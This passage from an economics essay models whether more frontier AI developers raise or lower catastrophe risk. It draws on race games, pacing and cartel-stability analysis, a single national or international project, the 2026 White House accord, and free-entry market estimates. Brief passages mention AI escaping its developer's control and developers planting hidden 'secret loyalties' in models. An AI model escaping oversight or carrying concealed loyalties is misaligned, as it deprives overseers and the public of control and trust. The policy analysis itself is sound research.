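Another weakness appears in very decisive contests. With α = 30 and a prize worth a tenth of the loss from catastrophe, the formula gives a 42 per cent probability of catastrophe for two players and 21 per cent for ten. But the formula accounts only for small changes in looseness. If all ten players were as loose as the formula predicts, one player could loosen its restrictions by a further 10 per cent and raise its chance of winning from 10 to 66 per cent, while adding only two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. When players can make such jumps, the safest stable outcome for ten players has a probability of catastrophe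 of about 34 per cent. Two players are still worse than ten, but by much less than the formula suggests.

### Why the race models disagree

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team bears the risk of its own carelessness only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win when there are more of them. In Polborn's contest, a player that makes its restrictions looser than everyone else's endangers itself whether or not it wins.

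Polborn's model is closer to Gan's. When Gan fixes each lab's hazard at its three-lab level, the part of the hurdle that comes from competition is 3k × v(N − 1)/(N(N + v)), where v is the prize divided by the lab's other stake. This is Polborn's formula apart from the multiplier 3k. With Gan's values, v is 3, and the pressure on each lab peaks at three labs in both models.

Gan and Polborn reach opposite conclusions about total risk because Gan adds up the hazards of all the labs, while Polborn counts only the least cautious lab's. Polborn's approach fits a danger that every frontier model shares past a certain level of capability or freedom. If one lab has already reached that level, a second lab there adds no risk. Gan's approach fits dangers that arise separately at each lab, such as a botched training run or a theft. Frontier AI probably carries both kinds of danger, so extra developers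 could make each lab a little more careful and still raise total risk.

Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which found that more firms make the race riskier. In that model safety uses up chips and engineers, so firms decide how to divide a budget. In his 2025 model they decide how far to restrict a system, and the only downside of restraint is a weaker product. The 2026 paper's findings do not rule out all entry, since a cautious public developer is among the policies that can improve welfare in some circumstances.

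### What a sole developer lacks

In Polborn's model, a lone developer is safe because it knows which level of looseness carries no risk and has no reason to exceed it. A real lone developer could misjudge the danger or want something that harms everyone else. The arguments for having several developers instead of one mostly concern these two possibilities.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that competitors have the expertise and the motive to expose one another's malpractice. They may also publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. Suppose a developer's own staff miss a dangerous flaw 20 per cent of the time and a rival's experts miss it 30 per cent of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss it 6 per cent of the time. The gain is smaller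 if they use the same tests, and it disappears if the harm happens before the rival gets access to the model.

Having several developers also lets outsiders compare them. If a company tells a regulator that a safeguard is impractical, the regulator can check whether a competitor already uses it. If there is only one developer, the regulator has to take its word or build comparable expertise of its own.

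Customers of a sole developer cannot leave for a safer product. This matters more if customers want safety and can recognise it, as Forethought notes. A business can see when a chatbot gives its clients bad legal advice, but it has much more trouble judging whether the next model might escape its developer's control. It would also bear only a small part of the harm from an escape.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models harm that customers notice. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer clients. Accidents cost those firms money. Both the provider and the firms can reduce accidents by paying for more safety training. The provider's training helps every firm, while a firm's own training helps only that firm.

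Competition makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, but those sales add nothing to the industry's total. In the model, the ratio of the private gain from cutting costs to the industry's gain is (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ), where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With γ at 0.5, the ratio is 1.33 for two firms and 2.33 for five. If the probability of an accident is inversely proportional to the amount of safety training, firms aim for 15 per cent more training than the industry optimum when there are two of them, and 53 per cent more when there are five.

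However, each firm has less reason to invest in safety as others join, because it sells less in a crowded market and so gains less from avoiding accidents. In the same example, going from two firms to five lowers each firm's target by about 17 per cent. The provider has more reason to invest, because its safety work helps more customers, but it recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. It may therefore invest less than its customers would collectively be willing to pay for.

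The model gives only limited support to having several frontier developers. It has a single provider, and only that provider's customers compete. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, treats the firms as identical and assumes that access to the provider's model does not let one firm drive out the rest. Even investment above the profit-maximising level may be too low for the public, since the firms count only the accident costs that fall on them. In the model, a sole provider is not fully rewarded for making its product safer, but Tsoy does not show that adding a second provider would fix this.

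### A single point of failure

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) points out that if hospitals and banks all depend on a few AI systems, a fault in one system can disrupt many of them at once. Suppose a system has a 1 per cent chance each year of a fault that stops every hospital using it. If one developer supplies all the hospitals, there is a 1 per cent chance that all of them stop. If three developers each supply a third and their faults are independent, the chance that all three systems fail in the same year is one in a million. Some hospitals stop in about 3 per cent of years, but usually only a third of them at a time, so the average number stopped per year is the same. The hospitals still running can usually take the patients.

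This is the opposite of the case for fewer developers, in which every extra lab adds to the danger. Extra developers help when society can survive one failure but must avoid several at once, and make things worse when a single failure is enough to cause an irreversible disaster.

Shared flaws would shrink this benefit, and Choi and colleagues cite evidence that developers increasingly build on the same few models and methods. They also model two firms deciding whether to release a technology now or test it first, and find that similarity makes racing more likely. This is because a firm that expects its rival's product to be safe whenever its own is safe has more to lose by letting the rival go first.

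The same model gives a reason to want a second developer. Early release reveals whether a technology is safe, and a second firm's release adds useful evidence when the two technologies differ. Competing firms may release too little, because each waits to learn from the other's experience. But in the model, a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and so prevent further harm. Also in the model, when the harm to society is large, it is best under most conditions for neither firm to release early.

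### Political power in few hands

A sole developer could be dangerous even if its AI worked as intended. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how market dominance might become political power. In its scenario, governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals give AI companies special legal treatment. The companies use this advantage to buy businesses in fields such as energy and logistics, and then become closely tied to the state because of security concerns. Once other countries' economies run on their systems, the AI companies can cut off a country or a company that displeases them, which Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, compares to calling a national strike.

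He presents this as an unlikely extreme and says it depends on how hard it is for others to catch up. A threat to withdraw service is much weaker if the customer can turn to another supplier of similar quality, so he regards competition policy as a critical tool. However, a second supplier offers little protection if it answers to the same government and receives the same orders.

The risk of a coup is a more direct concern. According to Forethought, a monopolist can keep its best systems for itself, whereas a developer with competitors has to sell them to keep up. A monopolist might also find it easier to give its AI secret loyalties (hidden dispositions to serve a particular person or group), because few outsiders would have the skill to detect them. Forethought's later note *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world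 government if AI then improved fast enough.

Several developers would prevent that only if they stayed close in capability. A company that pulled far enough ahead would have the power of a monopolist even with eight others still in business.

### Merging frontier work into one project

Some people who expect AI to become this powerful conclude that it should belong to a single project under government control. *IV. The Project*, a 2024 essay in former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* series, predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would fund the project.

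He first argues that a start-up cannot protect its models from the full effort of a foreign intelligence service, and that once a rival state has stolen the weights, the developer's caution no longer matters. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the same case and asserts that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. It also notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI" to Congress.

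Merging would also let the United States use part of its lead for safety. If the next training run looked dangerous, a single project could delay it by three months, while separate companies would first have to agree. Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation could keep up when the situation changed every week. He is not confident that a government project would be competent either, but thinks it would be better than leaving such decisions to start-ups.

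Forethought accepts that a merger would reduce racing among Western labs, though perhaps not by much, since regulation could also restrain them and teams inside one project can compete. The effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling chips might lengthen the American lead and leave more time for safety. But China might respond by merging its own labs, and pausing would be politically hard for a project founded to beat China.

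In Polborn's model, that response could produce the worst possible market. If today's nine American and Chinese frontier developers all have v = 0.5, the pressure toward recklessness is 0.047. If each country merged its labs, two players would remain and the pressure would more than double, to 0.100. This comparison assumes the two governments would be no more eager to win than the companies they replaced. A government might fear defeat more than a company does, which would increase the pressure, or care more about its citizens' survival, which would reduce it. Gan's calculations cannot settle this because they cover only one country's labs.

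A single project has some security advantages, because it has fewer separate systems to defend and better access to government protection. But it is also a more valuable target and might attract serious attacks earlier, before its defences are ready. Larger projects also have more of some weak points, such as staff and buildings, so a very large one could be more exposed than several small ones. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government could not secure several projects, though its authors say they are not security experts.

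The two sides disagree most about power. Aschenbrenner argues that private developers are the greater threat, because a chief executive in sole command of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could overthrow the government. He points out that democracies control their nuclear weapons through courts, elections and a military chain of command, not by giving several companies their own arsenals. He says those institutions have lasted for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested".

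But governments are restrained partly because they need people to carry out their orders. Aschenbrenner himself mentions generals who refuse illegal commands. He also says that a chief executive could stage a coup without employees' help, because AI would by then have replaced most of them. A president could do the same if AI had replaced soldiers and officials. Forethought finds no existing plan nearly strong enough to make a central project respect its checks and balances once it had such power.

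The paper's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but it stresses how uncertain this is. The conclusion would need reconsidering if only a single project could be made secure, or if regulation could not restrain competing labs. It also depends on putting the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent could accept everything the paper says about coups and still prefer a merger.

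So far the American government has kept the companies separate. The White House accord of September 2026, as Gan describes it, calls for each signatory to have an independent external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. This keeps several developers while adding some of the outside scrutiny that a merger is supposed to bring. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers the alternative, in which the American government takes over AGI development, and proposes seven features to make that less dangerous.

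### Sharing control of a single project

An international project would try to combine one developer with several controllers. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively prefers such a project to both a purely American one and regulated private companies. It models the project on Intelsat, the organisation countries set up to run communications satellites together. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries essential to making chips, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project, which would give the project at least a temporary monopoly.

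The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or choosing its goals, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The United States could therefore block a major decision but not make one alone.

The proposal also includes physical safeguards in case the United States tried to take over. Half the data centres would be in other member countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have switches that could shut the centres down. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

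The monopoly is meant to give the project time to slow down at dangerous moments. But the proposal would first speed AI up, by paying for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to get well ahead of everyone else. It treats earlier AGI as an acceptable tradeoff for more control over what follows. China could join but would not be a founding member, and if it stayed out, the race would continue. The note also concedes that an international body might be slow and bureaucratic, and that more participants could make secrets harder to keep.

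A more modest design would centralise only the most dangerous stage. Forethought suggests that a single project could be limited to initial training and safety testing, and required to share near-frontier models with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. Frontier training runs could then go wrong in only one place, and customers would still have a choice of suppliers. But the companies would depend on the project for every new model, and whoever controlled it could later change the rules and withhold the best systems.

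## The case that the number matters less than leads, prizes and rules

Two developers can be more dangerous than six if the two are evenly matched and the winner takes everything. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when every team's capability is public, the danger depends only on the size of the leader's lead and the enmity between teams. Extra teams matter only because they tend to shorten that lead. With enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 90 per cent when the leader is 0.05 ahead of its only rival, and 20 per cent when it is 0.4 ahead of the best of five rivals.

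On this view, a government should worry less about the number of companies than about how close they are in the race, how much the winner gains and which rules bind them all. The race models described so far can't fully test this idea, because each developer chooses only once, so it can't slow down in return for a rival doing the same. The heads of two labs have said they would like such an exchange. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

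### When two firms can pace each other

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and the institutions that deal with AI, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm goes above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike at any time.

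A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a lower rate, β, as its rival's capability rises. Suppose both start level on the threshold. If they race, their profits grow at α − β, but they face a hazard, h, which is constant in the simplest version. If they pace, meaning that both move along the threshold at speed g, their profits grow at only g(α − β), without risk. Pacing is at least as good for both of them if

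h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

A firm whose rival will race whatever happens faces a different choice. If it is ahead, it can slow to the threshold and avoid the hazard until the rival catches up. But it gives up (1 − g)α of growth, and gets no slowdown from the rival in return. So it slows down only if

h > (1 − g)α

For example, suppose that a year of development at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 40 per cent and cuts its rival's by 20 per cent. Suppose also that safety advances at half that speed and that firms discount the future at 30 per cent a year. The two cutoffs are then hazards of 10 and 20 per cent a year. The values below are multiples of current annual profit.

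| Hazard above the threshold (a year) | Value of racing | Value of pacing | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 5 | Racing |
| 15% | 4.0 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 25% | 2.9 | 5 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 5 per cent, either firm can secure a payoff of at least 6.7 by racing, whatever the other does, so no promise or threat will keep it at the slower pace. At 15 per cent, both firms can be kept at the slower pace by the threat that if either starts racing, both will race forever. The threat is believable because racing is also a stable outcome at that hazard.

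For the same reason, two firms that are already racing can keep racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows until its rival catches up, but the rival then keeps racing instead of pacing, and the leader ends up with about 1.5 per cent less than if it had never slowed. At 25 per cent, the firms are no longer stuck racing, because a leader gains by slowing even if its rival never will.

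Every row of the table has two firms, and they go from certain racing to stable pacing because the danger increases. Faster safety research has a similar effect. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, both cutoffs halve, so a hazard of 15 per cent is enough to rule out permanent racing. A government could therefore make restraint more likely by paying for safety research, without changing the number of companies.

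The result depends on where the firms start. If safety is already far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and the danger would continue during the wait. In the model, both firms also know the hazard, but real developers disagree about it. In the example, a firm that believed the hazard was 5 per cent would race even against a rival that put it at 25 per cent.

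### Hidden models

Labs often use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the capability. A firm can then cheat by racing in secret for the length of the lag, and it keeps its lead when its rival finds out and starts racing too.

In the example above, pacing survives a lag of up to 3.1 years if the hazard is 15 per cent, 13 months if it is 12 per cent, and six months if it is 11 per cent. These limits are long because the example assumes low rates. If the growth, discount and hazard rates were all ten times as high, as they might be when AI does most of the research, the limits would shrink to between 19 days and about four months. An outside evaluator with access to internal models would shorten the lag, and the economists suggest METR for the role.

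### Stopping for good

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that advance at a fixed speed and choose only when to stop for good. The danger comes from pushing the technology further, so it ends once both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the hazard equals the percentage gain in profit from continuing alone. A firm can safely stop there because its rival would see it stop and no longer gain by going on.

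A footnote extends this argument to any number of firms. The last one still running would stop, so the one before it can stop safely, and so on. But the stopping point can depend on the number of firms. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's profit is its share of a market that grows at rate b as its technology improves, and c measures how strongly a lead shifts market share. Two equally advanced firms continue until the hazard reaches b + c/2. The same calculation for N equally advanced firms gives b + c(1 − 1/N), because a firm with one Nth of the market can take the rest from others.

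With b at 0.3 and c at 1, two firms stop when the hazard reaches 0.8, and five firms stop when it reaches 1.1. If leads shifted market share half as strongly, five firms would stop at 0.7, sooner than the original two. In this example, weakening the effect of leads on market share more than offsets adding three competitors.

Long delays in learning that a rival has stopped can undo this. The firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues, so racing until disaster can become a stable outcome. In the paper's numerical example, that requires an average delay 15 times as long as the expected wait for the disaster. Delay alone is therefore a weak explanation for why firms that trust each other would race until disaster.

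Distrust does more harm. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where each firm suspects that its rival will never stop. Faster news about whether a rival has stopped then rewards the firm that stops first, because a willing rival follows sooner. But a firm also loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, which can undo a plan for both to stop on an agreed date.

Suppose each firm sees only an 8 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop. In the example, the firms always keep racing until disaster if news takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 times the expected wait for disaster. Slower news makes a joint stop possible again, and faster news makes it worthwhile to stop first. If the chance is above about 12 per cent, no delay has this effect. Better monitoring could therefore backfire, but in this example only between firms that barely trust each other.

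### When knowing a rival's position helps

Monitoring can also reveal how capable a rival is. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, that knowledge does more harm than good only if the race is highly decisive. An early draft of their work, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), gives an idea of how decisive it has to be. In that draft, a lead of d multiplies the odds of winning by e^(md), where m is decisiveness and e is the base of natural logarithms.

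In one simulation, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a lead of 0.1 wins more than about 65 per cent of the time (m above about 6). Even when any lead wins outright, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* put the probability of disaster in this example at about 49.5 per cent, whether capabilities are public or private. Emery and colleagues also found that it is never more dangerous for competitors to know nobody's capability, including their own, but labs that constantly test their models can hardly avoid knowing their own.

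The draft seems to conflict with the finding that hidden capabilities undermine pacing, but it models a different situation. Its competitors choose their safety level once, so they can use what they know about a rival only to decide how hard to race. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch and respond to each other, so they can hold each other to a slower pace. Publishing capabilities is therefore more likely to help if labs have first agreed how to respond when one pulls ahead.

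### One lab's restraint and a rule for everyone

Gan's model of three labs allows a direct comparison between slowing one lab and slowing all of them.

| Case | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All three labs race | 75% |
| One lab slows to the pace that would be best for all three together | 57% |
| A rule limits every lab to 10% of its computing power for capability research | 52% |
| A rule limits every lab to 5% | 40% |
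| The labs choose freely, but arriving early doesn't help to win the prize | 12% |
| A rule holds every lab to the pace that is best for all three together | 6% |

When one lab slows down, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 35 per cent, but they keep racing each other, so the industry gets only about a quarter of the benefit of the common rule. A voluntary promise by all three would not hold either, because each would gain by speeding up again. The 10 per cent limit achieves about as much as removing one of the three labs, which leaves the risk at 53 per cent, and the stricter rules achieve much more.

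Reducing the risk to 6 per cent requires something close to a halt, since each lab may spend only 0.06 per cent of its computing power on capability research. If the common rule may delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, it can reduce the risk to 47 per cent at best. When Gan starts from a risk of 25 per cent instead of 75, the rule reduces it to 4 per cent.

Under a common rule, the number of labs has no effect on risk in Gan's main version, because he divides the hazard equally among the labs. If each lab instead kept the hazard it has in an industry of three, six labs working at the slow pace would together have about an 11 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, which is twice the risk with three labs but far below the risk with two labs racing. So a strict rule, if one is possible, matters much more than the number of labs.

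### The White House accord

The nearest thing to a common rule so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. No Chinese lab signed. As Gan sets out, each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
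- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord includes no penalties and no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord leaves room for later legislation, and the White House is considering making the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

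A law that only repeated the four layers would not slow the race in Gan's model, because each lab would gain as much as before from speeding up. Audits could still lower the risk by making labs do more safety work. But raising every lab's safety share to 25 per cent of its computing power would leave the risk at 54 per cent if the labs kept racing, compared with 4 per cent under a common rule on speed. If audits instead made safety research more productive, the labs would race faster, which would cancel between a quarter and a third of the gain. The model leaves out whatever auditors might discover and prevent, so it may underestimate the value of audits.

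The external auditors could also show each lab that its rivals are not secretly racing ahead, which is the role Fudenberg and Koh have in mind for METR. But the accord does not require companies to publish audit results, and an auditor that reports only to the company it audits does not help rivals find out any sooner whether that company is racing ahead.

Adding a speed limit would raise antitrust questions, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Gan notes that even the regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. The Justice Department's guidance on qualifying joint ventures and standards work is fairly lenient, since it weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. But a court could see an agreement to develop better products more slowly as a cartel restricting output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes legislation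 and regulatory guidance to address these obstacles.

In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said that the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He also called it a blessing that one lab's model overtakes another's every week. In the models of Armstrong, Gan and their colleagues, however, such close competition is what makes the race dangerous.

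### How the number returns through agreement

If safety depends on an agreement, the number of developers matters again, because more parties have to keep it. The standard textbook model of a cartel shows why. N equal firms agree on a high price and share a total profit of 1 in each period. Any of them can undercut the others and take the whole profit once, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. If δ is the discount factor, or the value today of 1 received next period, keeping the agreement is worth (1/N)/(1 − δ) to each firm and cheating is worth 1. The firms keep to it only if

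δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

The minimum is 0.5 for two firms and 0.8 for five, because a firm with a smaller share has more to gain by cheating and less to lose afterwards.

A "period" is the time the others take to notice and respond, so the condition also sets a limit on that delay. The third column below assumes that firms discount the future by 10 per cent a year. The last column adds a 50 per cent chance each year that the race ends and leaves nothing to share, which could happen if one lab gained a permanent lead.

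| Developers | Minimum discount factor | Longest delay, slow market | Longest delay, race may soon end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 6.6 years | 10 months |
| 3 | 0.67 | 3.8 years | 6 months |
| 5 | 0.80 | 2.1 years | 3 months |
| 9 | 0.89 | 1.1 years | 2 months |

In a slow market, even nine developers could sustain an agreement if they detected cheating within a year. If the race may end soon, they would need to detect it within two months, which would be hard from public releases alone.

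The formula applies only partly to pacing. A lab that secretly speeds up does not capture the whole market immediately, so it gains less at first than a firm that undercuts a cartel. The punishment is also weaker, because rivals can match a price cut at once but may never catch up with a technical lead. Patience matters less too. In the version of Fudenberg and Koh's model with a constant hazard and no lag, the discount rate does not appear in either cutoff, and firms that see too little danger will race however patient they are. The expression 1 − 1/N reappears in the *Racing to Ruin* example, where it measures how much of the market a firm could still take from its rivals. That suggests larger groups would also find pacing harder, but neither paper works out a full pacing agreement among more than two firms.

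One lab that races is also enough to bring back the danger that a pacing agreement is meant to reduce, because the hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on the most capable firm. The cartel formula leaves out this weakness. If each lab has an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is 90 per cent with two labs but only 63 per cent with nine. A slower frontier would also let labs outside the agreement catch up, so the longer the agreement lasted, the more labs would have to join.

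National laws could reduce the number of parties to an agreement. If the United States and China each bound their own labs, the agreement would depend on trust between two governments rather than among nine companies, and the textbook minimum would fall from 0.89 to 0.5. Each government would still have to find out whether labs it could not inspect were cheating.

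## How many frontier developers the market can pay for

The race models take the number of developers as given, but a market can support only as many as its customers and investors will pay for. Economists call that limit the free-entry number, the number of firms at which one more entrant would lose money. It depends on the size of the market, the cost of competing and how hard the firms compete.

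### The free-entry number

In the simplest case, N equal firms sell the same product. Each pays a fixed cost F to be in the market and a running cost c per unit, and chooses how much to sell. Demand is linear, so the price is a − b × total sales.

A firm that sells q while its rivals together sell R earns q(a − b(q + R) − c) before its fixed cost. It earns the most when

a − c − bR − 2bq = 0

Because the firms are equal, R = (N − 1)q, and so q = (a − c)/(b(N + 1)). The price is then (a − c)/(N + 1) above the running cost, and each firm earns (a − c)²/(b(N + 1)²). Let S = (a − c)²/b stand for the size of the market, which works out at four times what a monopolist would earn before its fixed cost. Firms keep entering until S/(N + 1)² has fallen to F. If k = S/F, then

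(N + 1)² = k, so N = √k − 1

In a market with k = 64, one firm would earn 16 times the fixed cost, three would each earn 4 times the fixed cost, and seven would each earn just enough to cover it. With an eighth firm, each would earn only 0.79 times the fixed cost and lose money, so the market supports seven. If the fixed cost rises fourfold, k falls to 16 and the market supports only three.

Each new firm takes sales from the others and lowers the price, so the number of firms grows more slowly than the market. Going from three firms to seven requires a market four times as large. If the market and the fixed cost grow at the same rate, the number of firms doesn't change.

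As Carlton noted, a market can support fewer firms when competition is tougher. Firms in a cartel would share a monopolist's earnings of S/4, enough to support k/4 firms. If firms instead sell identical products and undercut each other, a second firm pushes the price down to the running cost, so neither firm can recover its fixed cost.

| How the firms compete | Firms at k = 64 | Firms at k = 16 |
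|---|---|---|
| Cartel | 16 | 4 |
| Each chooses how much to sell | 7 | 3 |
| Price war with identical products | 1 | 1 |

### When spending buys quality

In the formula, technology sets the fixed cost. The economist John Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), studied industries where firms choose how much to spend on research or advertising to make customers willing to pay more for the product. He called this spending an endogenous sunk cost because competition within the market determines its size.

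In a simple version of his model, customers spend a fixed total S on the product, and N equal firms each earn S/N² before paying for quality. If one firm raises its quality by 1 per cent, so that customers would pay 1 per cent more for its product, its earnings rise by 2(N − 1)²/N per cent. With four firms, that is 4.5 per cent. The improvement also raises what the firm spends on quality, by β per cent. Free entry makes earnings equal to spending, so firms stop improving when the two percentages match:

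β = 2(N − 1)²/N

The number of firms does not depend on the size of the market. If β is 4.5, there are four firms whether customers spend $160 billion a year or $640 billion. Each firm earns $10 billion in the smaller market and $40 billion in the larger one, and spends all of it on quality. A fifth firm would have to spend about $40 billion to compete in the larger market. If each firm's cost had stayed at $10 billion, the larger market would have supported eight firms.

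The number of firms depends instead on how much it costs to improve quality. When improvements are cheaper, with β at about 2.7, firms spend more to outdo each other and only three survive. Sutton made a more modest general claim, that in such industries the largest firms can keep a substantial share however big the market becomes.

### Whether frontier AI fits

Computing power is the largest cost for frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power, measured in Nvidia H100 chips, each of the five leading American developers used at the end of 2025.

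| Developer | Best estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years. Its spending on rented computing power rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to press reports compiled in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and the company has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. Anthropic started lower, but its spending has grown faster than OpenAI's, which is tripling each year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending at $433 million for 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

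Revenue has grown at a similar pace. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue rose from a rate of $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Anthropic accounted for about $65 billion of that and OpenAI for just over $40 billion. The gap is partly due to Anthropic counting the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Every other company that mainly develops models had revenue below $1 billion a year when last measured.

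This looks much more like Sutton's case than like a fixed cost set by technology. If competing at the frontier had a fixed cost, the leaders would have kept most of the extra revenue as profit. Instead, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The loss includes $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations, so the underlying business made a profit, but a small one for a company whose sales had grown twelvefold in a year.

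In the simple model, spending on quality would stay at a constant share of revenue, and on this point the fit is loose. Anthropic's computing costs fell from about 150 per cent of revenue in 2025 to 48 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 58 per cent in the third.

Spending more also doesn't reliably produce a better model. Z.ai and Moonshot were ahead of Google on the Intelligence Index in July 2026, although Google had far more chips. But customers pay mainly for the leading developers' models. China's top six AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Lower prices in China may explain part of that gap, so it is only rough evidence that customers value a small advantage in quality.

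### One training run and a year at the frontier

A single training run costs much less than staying at the frontier. One H100 chip running at 30 per cent of its peak speed would need about 93 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. At $2 an hour, close to Epoch AI's estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024, the run would cost about $185 million. Anthropic spent 22 times as much on computing power for research and training in 2025. Even a run ten times the size would have cost less than half of what Anthropic spent.

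Most of the rest goes to experiments. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research computing to test ideas rather than for final training runs, and that other labs follow the same pattern. A newcomer with $185 million could therefore train one large model if it already knew how, but could not pay for the experiments that lead to the next one. Renting a fleet the size of SpaceXAI's for a year at the same price would cost $10.8 billion.

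Developers also need computing power to serve their customers. OpenAI divided its capacity about evenly between serving and research in 2025. Epoch AI has compiled a breakdown for Anthropic from press reports and for two much smaller Chinese developers from their stock market filings.

| $ million | Anthropic, 2025 | Minimax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
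| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Computing for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| All expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

At that rate, Z.ai was spending about one-eleventh as much as Anthropic on research and training. It was also spending more than $11 for every dollar it earned, so it depended on investors more than Anthropic did.

These figures give a rough estimate of how many developers the market can pay for. You and Bye cite an estimate that customers were spending about $175 billion a year on generative AI in June 2026. If research and training take half of OpenAI's $50 billion, the same share as in 2025, they cost $25 billion a year. Setting S/N² equal to that cost gives N = √(175/25), or 2.6, so the market could pay for two developers. If a company could stay competitive on $5 billion a year, the market could pay for five.

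The estimate leaves out researchers' pay, counts customers' spending on applications and treats all firms as equal. It also ignores the growth that investors are paying for. But it helps explain why only two companies have large revenues from models while as many as nine train near the frontier. The labs at Google and Meta draw on their parent companies' profits, SpaceX backs SpaceXAI, and the Chinese developers spend far less. The number of developers can stay above the free-entry number as long as someone is willing to cover the losses.

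### The natural-monopoly argument

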